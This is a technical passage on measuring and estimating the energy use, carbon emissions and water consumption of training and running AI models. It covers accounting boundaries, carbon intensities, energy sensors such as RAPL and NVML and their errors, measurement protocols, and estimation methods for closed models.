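Most models in use today share part of their training with others. Olmo 3's developers used 315 megawatt-hours to train one 7-billion-parameter base model, which they then turned into two products. One of these, the Instruct version, took another 4.6 megawatt-hours of final training. The footprint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct could be 4.6 megawatt-hours if the base is left out, 162 if the base is split evenly between the two products, or 320 if the whole base is included. Each figure can be correct, but adding the 320 to a similar figure for the other product would count the base twice. The safest practice is to report the base's energy once and each derived model's extra energy separately.

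When outsiders make the derived models, usually nobody adds up the energy. Raza and colleagues argue that the total can exceed the footprint of the original. They use the example of Llama 3, an open model family from Meta with 146 documented derivatives. They assume that each derivative took 1 to 500 GPU-hours, depending on how much of the model its maker retrained, and estimate that all the derivatives together took 0.5 to 3 times as much computation as the base models.

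The estimate doesn't follow from those numbers. Even if all 146 derivatives had taken 500 GPU-hours, the highest figure, the total would be 73,000, which is less than 1% of the 7.7 million GPU-hours for the base models. Reaching half of the base models' total would require at least 7,700 derivatives. That many may exist, since Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts over two million models, datasets and applications. But the documented derivatives support only the narrower claim that retraining someone else's model usually adds little to the computation already used to train it.

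### Choosing a carbon intensity

Once the boundary is fixed, the energy has to be multiplied by a carbon intensity, and several can be correct for the same kilowatt-hour.

Location-based accounting uses the actual mix of power stations on the local grid. Market-based accounting gives a company credit for clean electricity it has bought on contract. For 2024, Elsworth and colleagues report a location-based average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour for Google's data centres. Clean-power purchases reduce this by 251 grams, to a market-based figure of 94. The study uses only the lower figure to calculate emissions per prompt.

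The case for the market-based figure is that contracts can pay for new wind farms, solar plants and other clean generation, and a company that pays for clean power has some right to show it. Google estimated, according to Trellis, that its 2025 emissions would have been five times as large without its clean-energy contracts and efficiency work. But the market-based figure can fall while the electricity reaching the computers barely changes. Between 2023 and 2024, Google's market-based figure fell by 30%, from 135 to 94 grams, while its location-based figure fell by 6%, from 366 to 345.

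The choice between market-based and location-based figures affects claims about progress. Google says that the emissions of its median prompt fell 44-fold in a year. Energy per prompt fell 33-fold, and most of the remaining reduction came from a lower market-based intensity. Google reports a 47-fold fall in the emissions from electricity alone, which would have been about 35-fold with location-based figures. Most of the improvement is still real, but energy per prompt is a better measure for a programmer who wants to know whether the software improved.

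A common carbon intensity is often better for comparing models, because the results then depend on how much electricity each one used and not on its local grid. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first model of that name, used the US average of 385 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. It also gave training emissions based on each model's local grid, which were 27 tonnes for BLOOM and 82 tonnes for OPT, a model of the same size. Dividing by the two grids' intensities gives about 474 megawatt-hours for BLOOM and 355 for OPT. At the US average, BLOOM would emit about 182 tonnes and OPT 137, which reverses their ranking.

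All of these are average intensities, which divide a grid's total emissions by the electricity it supplies. The marginal intensity is the emissions caused by one extra kilowatt-hour. Suppose nuclear and hydroelectric stations supply 60% of a grid's power with almost no emissions, and gas-fired stations supply the other 40% at 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average intensity is about 180 grams per kilowatt-hour. But if the clean stations are already at full output, a new job makes the gas-fired stations burn more, so the marginal intensity is 450 grams per kilowatt-hour.

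Average intensity suits a yearly account, because it shares out the emissions that actually occurred, while marginal intensity suits a decision about whether or where to run a job. Marginal intensity is harder to find, because it requires working out which station would have run less without the job. It can also depend on how steadily a job draws power. During OLMo training, GPU power fell from over 600 watts to just over 100 whenever the program saved its progress, and then jumped back. Morrison and colleagues explain that grids meet sharp rises in demand with stations that can start quickly, which generally burn fossil fuels. They still use average intensities for their footprint, as do the BLOOM and Google accounts.

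The period over which carbon intensity is averaged also matters. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the energy of a prompt in May 2025 by the average intensity for 2024. A yearly average is reasonable for a service that runs day and night, but it can mislead for a short job. On a grid with much solar power, the intensity might average 300 grams per kilowatt-hour over a year but be 150 at midday and 450 at night. A job that uses 10 kilowatt-hours would emit 3 kilograms by the yearly average, but 1.5 at midday or 4.5 at night. Hourly data are worth using when a job is short or its owner can choose when to run it. They matter less for a training run that lasts for weeks, which spans every hour of the day, or for a chatbot, which has to answer prompts as they arrive.

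Yearly averages also make companies that buy clean power look better, because surplus solar electricity bought in June can offset gas-fired electricity used on a December night. Matching purchases to use hour by hour is stricter, and Google describes round-the-clock carbon-free power as an ambition.

### Water at the site and at the power station

Data centres that cool their equipment by evaporating water lose that water to the air. Many power stations also evaporate water, either to cool steam or from the reservoir behind a dam. A full account of operation includes both:

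**water = energy × (litres per kWh at the site + litres per kWh at the power station)**

Google's data centres consume an average of 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour at the site. The data centre in Texas that trained most of the OLMo models circulates its cooling water in a closed loop and consumes none, but the power stations that supply it consume 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. Olmo 3 still used 15.9 million litres, nearly all of it at power stations.

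Electricity supplies with similar carbon intensity can consume different amounts of water. The OLMo developers trained a 13-billion-parameter model in Iowa, where they estimated that power stations consumed 3.10 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, and a 7-billion-parameter model in Texas. The two grids had almost the same carbon intensity. The larger model emitted about twice as much carbon as the smaller one (101 tonnes against 52) but consumed more than four times as much water (892,000 litres against 202,000).

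Generating a data centre's electricity usually takes more water than the site itself uses. Farid, Towkee and Nasreen (2026), in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, cite an estimate that electricity generation accounted for roughly 75% of the water that US data centres used in operation in 2018. Cutting water use at the site can increase water use at power stations, because evaporative cooling uses less electricity than other kinds of cooling.

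Water figures also differ in whether they count withdrawal, meaning all the water taken from a source, or consumption, meaning the part that does not return. Google consumes about 80% of what it withdraws. Consumption is the better measure of the effect on local supplies, but a litre matters more in a desert than in a rainy region. Farid and colleagues tried to account for this by weighting each litre by local water stress. In their simulation, the weighted water per request varied 11.8-fold between data centres, but nearly all of that range comes from the weights, which run from 1 to 11 on a scale the researchers chose. A weighted figure can help to decide where to run a job, but it should be reported alongside the physical number of litres.

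### Google's prompt and Mistral's answer

Critics of Google's study objected mainly that it counted clean power purchases when calculating emissions and left out the water used by power stations. Calma's 2025 article for The Verge, *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, quoted Shaolei Ren, who studies the water use of AI at the University of California, Riverside, as saying, "They're just hiding the critical information." Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher on the energy use of data centres, argued that Google should have given location-based emissions as well. Ren also objected that Google compared its median, which covers only water used on site, with his own estimate of up to 50 millilitres, which covers average use and includes power-station water. Google did not say how long its median prompt was.

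Google declined to answer most of Calma's questions on the record. Its paper counts the carbon that power stations emit, so it is hard to see why it should leave out the water they use, even though it limits the boundary to activities under the company's operational control. The criticism about carbon is also correct, but "hiding" is too strong a word, because the paper prints the location-based intensity and anyone can redo the calculation.

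At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 94, the prompt's electricity emits 0.083 grams. Adding the study's 0.010 grams for hardware gives 0.093 grams, about three times the published figure. The two OLMo sites give a plausible range for power stations' water use of 1.29 to 3.10 litres per kilowatt-hour. This would add 0.3 to 0.7 millilitres per prompt, for a total of about 0.6 to 1.0. These corrections are proportionally large, but a median prompt still has a very small footprint. That supports Masley's objection, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, that coverage like The Verge's would reinforce the belief that chatbots add significantly to a person's water use.

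Mistral AI, a French developer, published much higher figures a month before Google. According to *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, produces 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and consumes 45 millilitres of water. These figures come from a life-cycle assessment, which tries to include every stage from making the hardware to using it. The company recommends using location-based emissions for such studies.

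| | Google, median prompt | Mistral, 400-token answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon as published | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | 38 |
| Carbon with Google's location-based intensity | 0.093 g | 1.14 g | 12 |
| Water as published | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | 170 |
| Water with power stations added for Google | 0.6–1.0 mL | 45 mL | 45–80 |

Carbon accounting thus explains about a threefold difference, and power-station water explains a two- to fourfold one. The other differences are harder to quantify:

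- **Length.** Mistral's figure is for 400 tokens. Google's median answer may be shorter, and energy rises with length.
- **Manufacturing.** Both carbon figures include hardware, but Mistral's covers servers and other upstream impacts more broadly. Its water figure also includes manufacturing, while Google's doesn't. Mistral says that GPUs account for a significant portion of the total and that it had to approximate their manufacturing impacts.
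- **The model.** Mistral's assessment concerns Large 2, and the company found that impacts grow roughly in proportion to a model's size. Google uses small models for some requests, and others that activate only part of their parameters for each token.
- **The service.** Google designs its own chips and has enough traffic to fill large batches.

Mistral did not publish the energy per answer, the carbon intensity or a breakdown by component, so outsiders can't divide the remaining twelvefold gap among these causes. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at Google's location-based intensity, the answer would have used 3.3 watt-hours, but both assumptions are probably wrong. The published figures don't show that Gemini is 38 times cleaner than Le Chat, or even 12 times cleaner after correction.

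Mistral worked with France's ecological transition agency and had two outside consultancies review its study, whereas Vahdat and Dean note that no independent third party verified Google's data. Google, however, explained its boundary and calculation in far more detail. Mistral also reported 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for Large 2 as a whole. It called this the footprint of training but said it applied "after 18 months of usage", so a reader can't tell how much use the figure includes.

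### One job with two boundaries and two grids

Suppose eight GPUs train a model for 250 hours and draw an average of 500 watts each. The chips use 1,000 kilowatt-hours. A narrow boundary counts only this electricity, while a wider one also includes the rest of the server, the cooling and the manufacturing. Multiplying by the Olmo 3 factors of 1.74 for other equipment and 1.2 for PUE brings the electricity to 2,088 kilowatt-hours. Manufacturing adds 0.013 kilograms of carbon emissions for each of the 2,000 GPU-hours, or 26 kilograms.

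The job could run on the French grid that powered BLOOM's training, at 57 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, or on the grid that powered GPT-3's training, at 429 grams.

| Boundary | 57 g/kWh | 429 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 57 kg | 429 kg |
| Server, cooling and manufacturing included | 145 kg | 922 kg |

The largest result is 16 times the smallest, though the chips did the same work with the same energy. The grid affects the result more than the boundary does here. With the wider boundary, switching grids changes the result more than sixfold, while widening the boundary on either grid multiplies it by two or slightly more. Manufacturing makes up 18% of the total on the cleaner grid and 3% on the dirtier one.

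Development could easily outweigh both choices of equipment. If the project had the same proportion of trial runs as Olmo 3, the 922 kilograms would rise to about 4,800. Under market-based accounting, the 922 kilograms would instead fall to about 270 if the data centre's operator bought clean power in the same proportion as Google did in 2024.

The water figure depends on a different property of the grid, which is how much water its power stations use per unit of electricity. With the wider boundary, the total is about 2,700 litres at the rate for the Texas site or 6,500 litres at the rate for the Iowa site. If the data centre cools its machines in a closed loop, the figure for the site alone would be zero.

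## Measuring energy on a machine you control

The eight-GPU example assumed an average draw of 500 watts per chip. Anyone who controls the machine can instead measure the draw with a meter at the wall socket, sensors in the chips, or a software package that reads those sensors. These instruments cover different parts of the machine, so their readings differ even when they all work correctly.

| Instrument | What it covers | What it leaves out | New readings |
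|---|---|---|---|
| Wall meter | The whole machine, with fans and power-supply losses | How the total divides among parts and programs | Up to 10–50 a second on laboratory models |
| RAPL | The processor and often the memory | GPU, disks, fans, power-supply losses | About 1,000 a second |
| NVML | The GPU board, with its own memory | The rest of the computer | 10–50 a second |
| CodeCarbon, Zeus, pyJoules | Parts with RAPL or NVML readings, sometimes with assumed values for others | Usually disks, fans, power-supply losses | Depends on the settings |

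### The meter at the wall

A plug-in energy meter sits between the socket and the computer's plug and measures all the electricity the machine draws. A basic one costs less than 10 euros. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) pointed a camera at the meter's display and wrote software to read the digits before and after each run, so the experiments could continue overnight. Laboratory meters are faster and more precise. In *Comparison and Analysis of Software and Hardware Energy Measurement Methods*, Koszczał, Matuszek and Czarnul used one that updates every 100 milliseconds, with a basic error of 0.1% of the reading plus 0.05% of the measuring range.

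A wall meter gives a single total, so it can't separate the GPU from the processor or one program from another. Users of a shared cluster usually can't attach one. Many servers, however, contain a management controller, a small separate computer that reports the power of the whole server. Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model*, combined its readings with the processor's counters on a French supercomputer. These controllers can report infrequently. The one that Jay, Ostapenco and colleagues (2023) describe in *An experimental comparison of software-based power meters* gave a reading every five seconds, which is often enough for an hour-long job but not for a ten-second one.

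### The processor's counters

Intel's processors have kept running totals of the energy they use since 2011, through an interface called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). AMD added a similar interface in 2017. Jay and colleagues explain that Intel's first version estimated energy from the chip's activity, while later versions measure it. AMD's interface resembles Intel's first version. *HPC HW POWER MONITORING*, an online guide, gives a typical error of 5–10% compared with external meters.

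RAPL keeps separate energy totals for different parts of the machine, and it is easy to add the wrong ones. The "package" total covers the whole processor, so adding the "core" total to it counts the cores twice. Many Intel machines also have a separate total for memory. Raffin and Trystram (2024), in *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption*, found that the package total does not include memory, even though Linux lists memory under the package.

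Each total also returns to zero when its 32-bit register is full, which takes about a minute at high power. Suppose the register holds 12,000 joules, as much as a 200-watt processor uses in 60 seconds. A 30-second run that starts with the counter at 10,000 uses 6,000 joules and ends with the counter at 4,000. Subtracting the first reading from the last gives minus 6,000 joules, and adding 12,000 corrects the result. Longer runs are riskier because the counter can pass its starting point again, which makes the result positive but far too small.

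Van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *It's Not Easy Being Green*, found negative readings in the data files of a widely cited comparison of programming languages. The comparison's measuring tool read the counter only at the start and end of a run, included reserved bits that do not belong to the total, and converted the readings to decimal numbers before subtracting them. Van Kempen and colleagues expect that the negative values did not reach the published results because the original team removed outliers. Their own tool reads the counter once a second and subtracts the raw whole numbers before converting them.

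Raffin and Trystram found overflow bugs in many other tools, and some remain unfixed. Developers can easily miss such a bug if they test on a lightly loaded laptop, where the register takes much longer to fill. The simplest protection is to read RAPL through Linux's perf-events interface, which corrects for overflow and keeps 64-bit totals.

RAPL also can't assign energy to a program, because it reports energy for the whole processor, including idle cores and anything running in the background. Van Kempen and colleagues fitted a curve to measurements from a server with 128 logical cores. By that curve, power is 246 watts with one core busy and rises by 31 watts each time the number of busy cores doubles, reaching about 463 watts with all 128. Power is thus more than half its full-load level even when 127 cores are idle. Comparing a single-core program with a parallel one on such a machine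 mostly measures how well each program uses the cores.

### The GPU's sensor

The NVIDIA Management Library, or NVML, gives programs access to the power sensor on Nvidia's GPU boards. The command-line tool nvidia-smi prints the same readings. These readings leave out the host computer, whose energy use is hard to infer from the GPU's. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used a simple regression to predict a whole system's energy use from NVML readings, and the average error ranged from 28.5% to 44.2%, depending on the language model.

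Timing causes larger errors. *Magneton* (Pan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPU makers' sensor interfaces update only 10 to 50 times a second and can lag by hundreds of milliseconds. A single GPU operation often takes less than one millisecond, so a reading may reflect the chip's earlier work. According to the paper, the resulting readings can differ from those of a physical meter by up to 80%.

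Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested nvidia-smi on more than 70 GPUs. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between high and low power at controlled intervals. For the cards they had physical access to, they compared nvidia-smi's readings with those from a meter on the card's power supply, which took 5,000 samples a second. Under a steady load, the error was mostly within 5% of the reading. Nvidia's documentation gave the error as 5 watts, but 5% of an H100's 700 watts is 35 watts. On any one card, the error was almost perfectly proportional to the power drawn, so nvidia-smi can still show which of two programs draws more power on that card. It is less reliable for comparing two cards, because one may read high and the other low.

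The readings were much less accurate under a changing load. On the A100 and H100, two common data-centre chips, the sensor samples only 25% of the running time. Yang and colleagues ran nine real programs, including image recognition and language processing, on two kinds of GPU. When they ran each program once and used the readings without correcting them, the energy figure was wrong by 39% on average. When they repeated the programs and corrected for the sensor's delay, the error fell to 4.9%, about the same as under a steady load. They also found that on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, the "instant" GPU reading included the processor's power.

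Some GPUs also keep a running energy total, as RAPL does. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers this total to NVML's power reading, which averages over one second and so blurs short bursts of work. Not every card has this counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found none on its workstation cards, but did find one on a server card where nvidia-smi had indicated there was none, so querying NVML directly is worthwhile.

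The energy counter saves users from adding up power samples themselves, but it may miss whatever the power sensor misses. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that simple use of the counter on an A100 or H100 is unreliable because the sensor samples power only part of the time. *MelT* (2026) reports that the counter agreed with power multiplied by time to within 1%. The agreement is a good check on the arithmetic but weak evidence of accuracy, because both figures probably come from the same sensor.

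### Packages that read the sensors

CodeCarbon, pyJoules and Zeus handle the counters for programmers. CodeCarbon also converts the energy into carbon emissions. Zeus measures between two points that the programmer marks in the code, and Pan and colleagues say it needs at least 100 milliseconds between them. All three depend on the underlying sensors, and a package can add its own errors. For example, Raffin and Trystram found that pyJoules's timing method leaves uneven gaps between readings.

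The same package can measure energy use on one machine and only estimate it on another. CodeCarbon reads RAPL and NVML where it can, but it uses fixed coefficients for memory and leaves out storage and networks, according to *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (2025). Without a hardware reading, it estimates the chip's power draw as half of its rated power, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026). The log should therefore record which method produced each figure.

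Fischer compared CodeCarbon 3.0.1's estimates with wall meter readings on a workstation with one RTX 4090 GPU. Fischer ran thirty image classifiers for two minutes each and twenty language models for fifteen minutes each, averaging three runs per model. CodeCarbon's estimates reflected the differences between models but were consistently 20–30% too low. Assuming a fixed 300 watts for the GPU gave errors from 40% too low to 40% too high, partly because Nvidia rates this card at 450 watts.

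Fischer also warns of much higher errors when models run only on the processor. In most cases, the error in joules for 1,000 images was more than ten times the error on the GPU. The percentage error may be no worse, because a processor can take far longer than a GPU to classify the same images and so use far more energy.

An earlier test, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), found a smaller shortfall. In two experiments on a French research cluster, CodeCarbon reported 96% and 80% of the metered energy, and CarbonTracker, a similar package, reported 66% and 64%. Jay and colleagues compared several tools with an external meter on a server with eight GPUs. According to Koszczał and colleagues, the software readings had a correlation of about 0.95 with the meter's, but the gap between them varied.

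Much of this shortfall arises because the wall meter includes fans and power-supply losses that the software can't read. A correction factor calculated for a particular machine and kind of work is better than a standard one, and it can be found by borrowing a wall meter for a day and running a typical job. Fischer's results imply multiplying CodeCarbon's figure by 1.25 to 1.43, but on the cluster where CodeCarbon reported 96%, that would produce an overestimate of 20–37%.

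Reading the counters uses energy too. Diamond and Stoico (2026), in *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?*, polled RAPL 1,000 times a second with five existing tools, and the test programs took between 0.25% and 46.75% longer. Three of the tools had to be modified to run that fast, so the results don't reflect normal use. At one reading a second, the overhead is usually negligible. Raffin and Trystram found no significant slowdown from their own small tool at up to ten readings a second, and that rate is high enough to catch overflows.

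### A protocol for comparing two programs

A comparison of two versions of a program is more reliable when the machine runs only what the test needs, because the sensors include the energy used by everything else. It also helps to give both versions the same number of cores and fix the clock speeds, since a chip that changes its own speed adds variation unrelated to the code. With one core, a fixed low speed and no unnecessary processes, van Kempen and colleagues measured 189.8 watts across their benchmarks, give or take 0.5. Measuring the footprint in normal use, however, requires the normal clock settings.

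Next, record the idle power for a few minutes. After a heavy job, wait at least half a minute first, because in Jay and colleagues' tests the GPUs took 20–30 seconds to settle. The baseline shows whether something is running in the background, and it allows a second, "net" figure:

**net energy = measured energy − idle power × running time**

Subtracting idle energy can reverse a comparison. Suppose program A draws 300 watts for 10 seconds and program B draws 200 watts for 16 seconds, on a machine that idles at 100 watts. A uses 3,000 joules and B uses 3,200. Subtracting the idle energy leaves 2,000 joules for A and 1,600 for B. The net figure is right if the machine stays on for the same time anyway, because it would have used the idle energy without the program. The full figure is right if the machine switches off or starts another job as soon as the program ends. It is best to report both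 figures and the idle power.

Each program should run a few times before recording starts, because the first pass may include compiling code, filling caches and raising the chip's temperature. In one of van Kempen and colleagues' Java tests, the first pass took 2.7 times as long as the average over 15 passes. Skipping the warm-up makes sense only if the program also starts cold in real use, as with a script that someone runs once a day.

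The recorded run should last much longer than the interval between sensor readings. If the sensor updates every 100 milliseconds, a 150-millisecond task gets one or two new readings, and these may reflect earlier activity. The remedy is to repeat the task many times and divide the total energy by the number of repetitions. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the task 32 times in a row or for at least five seconds. On GPUs that sample only part of the time, they add eight short pauses so that the sensor samples different parts of the task. *MelT* instead extends each run until the energy counter has advanced by at least 30 of its smallest steps, which limits the rounding error.

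A drawback of repetition is that data from the last pass may still be in fast memory. Changing the inputs between passes helps if real inputs also change. The program must wait for the GPU to finish before it takes the final reading. The CPU sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result, so a timer can stop while the GPU is still computing.

If someone runs version A all morning and version B all afternoon, the effect of a warmer room or another user's job can be mistaken for a difference between the versions. Repeating the whole measurement in random order reduces this risk. Raffin and Trystram spread their tests over about a month, running three repetitions of one configuration, then three of the next, and starting again after the last. Random order also guards against disturbances that happen to follow the same cycle as the tests.

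The results need a measure of spread as well as an average. Suppose version A averages 1,000 joules and version B 970, each with a standard deviation of 40 over five runs. The 30-joule difference has a standard error of about 25, so it could easily be chance. With 30 runs each and the same spread, the standard error falls to about 10 and the saving becomes credible. But more runs won't reveal that a sensor always reads 5% low. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) deals with this by comparing versions on the same machine, where a proportional error cancels out of the ratio.

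The energy measured per answer depends on whether loading and start-up are included, so it helps to decide this beforehand and state the choice. If a model takes 20 seconds to load at 150 watts, loading uses 3,000 joules. If each answer then uses 50 joules, the average including loading is 3,050 joules for a single answer but 50.3 over 10,000 answers. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures language models only while the server is handling its largest permitted batch, which leaves out the start and end of the test, when batches are smaller. This is a sensible way to represent a busy service, but it would understate the energy per answer of a quiet one.

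Measurement software should keep the raw readings and record a failed reading as missing rather than as zero, because a zero would pull down the average and make the program look more efficient than it is. The software behind *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* never accepts zero as a measurement and stores the source of every energy figure beside it.

### Dividing joules by seconds

Anyone can check a published energy figure without equipment. One watt is one joule per second, so dividing the reported joules by the reported seconds gives the average power:

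**average watts = joules ÷ seconds**

Dividing the measured energy in joules by the elapsed time in seconds gives the average power in watts, which should lie between the idle and maximum power of whatever the instrument covered. The time must be elapsed time, not processor time summed across cores. If the reported energy excludes idle consumption, that consumption needs to be added back before the comparison.

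Suppose a report gives 540,000 joules of GPU energy for a 40-minute training run on one 300-watt card. Forty minutes is 2,400 seconds, so the average power is 225 watts, which is plausible for a busy 300-watt card.

Now suppose the same report gives 9,000 joules of processor energy for ten minutes of data preparation, on a processor that idles at 60 watts and can draw 200. Dividing 9,000 joules by 600 seconds gives 15 watts, a quarter of the idle power. The figure must be wrong, and counter overflow is a likely cause. If the processor drew an average of 155 watts, it used 93,000 joules. A register that holds 12,000 joules would have filled up and restarted from zero seven times, losing 84,000 joules and leaving the 9,000 in the report.

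A result above the maximum suggests a different mistake, such as confusing millijoules with joules or stopping the timer before the GPU had finished.

A result can be accurate even when it is far below the rated power. In the ML.ENERGY tests, Chung and colleagues found that an estimate from rated power overstated the energy of one small language model on an H100 by a factor of 4.1, so the chip drew only about a quarter of its rating. An inaccurate figure can also pass the test. If the training run's 225 watts were 30% too low, the true draw would be about 320 watts, slightly above the card's rating. But if a reading of 150 watts had the same error, the true draw would be about 214 watts, well below the rating, and the test would miss the error. If every run on a 300-watt card works out at exactly 150 watts, the software has probably reported half the rated power instead of measuring the draw.

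## Estimating energy when no meter can be attached

Most people who use a large language model reach it through another company's servers, so they can't measure its energy use directly. Neither can someone assessing a training run from a published paper, because the run is over and the machines belong to someone else. Both have to estimate, and every method of estimating uses assumptions in place of missing data.

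For a service that answers many people at once, the energy per token depends on two quantities:

**joules per token = server power in watts ÷ tokens per second**

Suppose a server draws 12 kilowatts including cooling, roughly what a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips needs at full load. If it generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, each token takes 2.4 joules, and a 500-token answer takes 1,200 joules, or 0.33 watt-hours. If it generates only 250 tokens a second, each token takes 48 joules and the same answer takes 6.7 watt-hours. An outsider who knows the type of server can probably guess its power to within a factor of two. Throughput is much harder to guess, because it depends on how many requests the operator processes together.

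The example slightly exaggerates the gap by keeping power constant. In *From Prompts to Power*, Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025) ran Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, on 16 GPUs. With a single prompt, the GPUs generated 300 tokens in 15.4 seconds and used 21.7 watt-hours. With 100 prompts at once, they generated 30,000 tokens in 29.4 seconds and used 60.4 watt-hours, or 0.60 watt-hours per prompt. Throughput rose 52-fold, while average power rose by less than half, from 5.1 to 7.4 kilowatts.

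### Rated power multiplied by time

The simplest estimate multiplies the rated power of the chips by the hours they ran. Many papers on training disclose both figures, and online calculators such as ML CO2 Impact use this method. It assumes that a chip draws its rated power the whole time.

Del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *How to use model architecture and training environment to estimate the energy* by training image classifiers on a cheap GPU, a better desktop GPU and a computing cluster, then comparing measured energy with the calculators' estimates. ML CO2 Impact's estimates were always too high, with a typical error of 159 kilojoules per run (the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight). Green Algorithms, which scales the rated power by how busy the GPU is, had a slightly smaller error of 133 kilojoules, but its estimates were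 sometimes too low. Power did not rise in proportion to GPU use, and the relationship differed between GPUs. Del Rey and colleagues consider Green Algorithms more troublesome for comparisons because a reader can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

In most cases, power settled after about ten passes through the training data, so the researchers measured five later passes and extrapolated to the whole run. This reduced the typical error to between 7 and 11 kilojoules. Anyone who can borrow the same type of machine for an hour can use this method. For BLOOM, the researchers suggest using a short trial run instead of rated power, because repeating the full training would be impractical.

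Users of a closed model don't know the hours either, but they can time the answers. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) tested this idea on Mistral's models, which can be downloaded or used over the internet, and found that computation times on the company's servers corresponded to those on local machines. Response time can therefore help identify the kind of machine, but it doesn't show how many users share it. In the Llama test, each of the 100 users waited 29.4 seconds. Multiplying that wait by the GPUs' 7.4 kilowatts gives 60 watt-hours for one answer, which is a hundred times too much because the users shared the GPUs. For a busy service, this mistake is far larger than any error in the rated power.

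### Operations divided by efficiency

A second method starts from the model's design:

**energy = operations ÷ (operations per second the chip achieves) × power**

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 200 billion operations, so a 500-token answer takes 100 trillion. A chip rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second, drawing 1,000 watts including its share of the server and cooling, would take a tenth of a second at full speed and use 100 joules, or 0.028 watt-hours. But a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. At 10% of its rated speed, the answer uses 0.28 watt-hours, and at 1% it uses 2.8. This assumed percentage, called utilisation, is the largest source of error in the estimate, and a closed model's number of parameters is also a guess. Epoch AI, a research group, used this method in 2025 to estimate 0.30 watt-hours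 for a 500-token answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Newer versions of the method add the energy used by memory. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) describes a version for H100-class chips that treats reading the prompt and writing the answer separately. It includes terms for fetching the parameters, storing the context and rereading it. The paper presents this version as a way to compare models and check designs, not as a replacement for a meter.

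These refinements add their own assumptions. The cache-aware estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues uses a model with the same kinds of terms. They applied it to a typical request from their engineer's coding agent. The request had 804 new tokens, 153,355 tokens of stored context and 389 tokens of output.

| Treatment of the stored context | Energy of the request |
|---|---|
| EcoLogits, which charges only for output | 0.71 Wh |
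| Their model, with stored context free | 0.66 Wh |
| Their model, with stored context read again for each new token | 11.5 Wh |
| Their model, with stored context processed as if new | 30.1 Wh |

The third row most faithfully describes what the chip does, so the true value is probably above the first two rows and below the last. The exact value is uncertain because the underlying model reproduced measured energy to within 5–27% for requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens, but the agent's contexts were hundreds of times longer. The logs that supply the token counts can also be incomplete. Here, the main log recorded only the last call of each helper agent and so missed about nine-tenths of the tokens the helpers processed. Correcting this changed the energy estimate by only about 5%, but the error would be larger for an agent that delegates more of its work.

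### An open model as a stand-in

A third method measures the energy per token of an open model and applies it to a closed one that seems similar. The only other input is the number of tokens. The measurement already includes the effects of memory traffic, idle arithmetic units and the other details that complicate the operations method.

A model of similar size can still be a poor stand-in. Caravaca and colleagues ran the same number of prompts on the same GPU through two small open models of nearly the same size, OPT-2.7B and Gemma 2B, and OPT used more than twice as much energy.

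Test conditions can cause much larger errors. AI Energy Score, a public benchmark from Hugging Face and Salesforce, gave 1.72 watt-hours per query for Llama 3.1 70B without batching or dedicated serving software. Caravaca and colleagues measured about 0.08 watt-hours with both, for answers of 300 tokens. The two tests used different prompts, but most of the 20-fold gap comes from how the machine served the model. A benchmark like AI Energy Score can still rank models fairly if it tests them all under the same conditions, but multiplying its figures by the number of ChatGPT users would greatly overestimate the total energy used.

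### Statistical models fitted to measurements

A researcher can measure many models, rather than one stand-in, and fit a formula that predicts the energy use of others. The study by Caravaca and colleagues is among the largest of this kind, with more than 32,500 measurements covering almost a million prompts and 21 combinations of GPUs. Of the 155 model architectures measured, 55 are existing models and the rest are variants in which the researchers changed one feature at a time, such as the number of layers.

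Parameter count alone explained only 49% of the variation in energy. Output length affected energy more than input length did. On an A100 GPU, lengthening the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens multiplied the energy by 2.2 on average, while lengthening the answer by the same amount multiplied it by 11.

The best predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees fitted to different samples of the data. Its inputs were token counts, batch size, model design and hardware, including memory bandwidth. Its average error was 8% in repeated tests on measurements excluded from the fitting, and 10% on Qwen2.5-14B, a model excluded entirely. In 125 tests on batches of prompts with mixed lengths, the error was 14%. A linear formula with the same inputs had an error of about 200%, because energy depends on combinations of features, such as a large model on a chip with little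 memory.

The most damaging assumption is that a new case resembles the cases in the data. Qwen2.5-14B is a fairly easy test because the researchers also measured several other sizes of Qwen2.5. A closed frontier model on unknown hardware is much less like the models they measured. The team nevertheless built a browser extension that estimates the energy of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, using a model size inferred from benchmark scores and open equivalents. Its error could be far more than 14%, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

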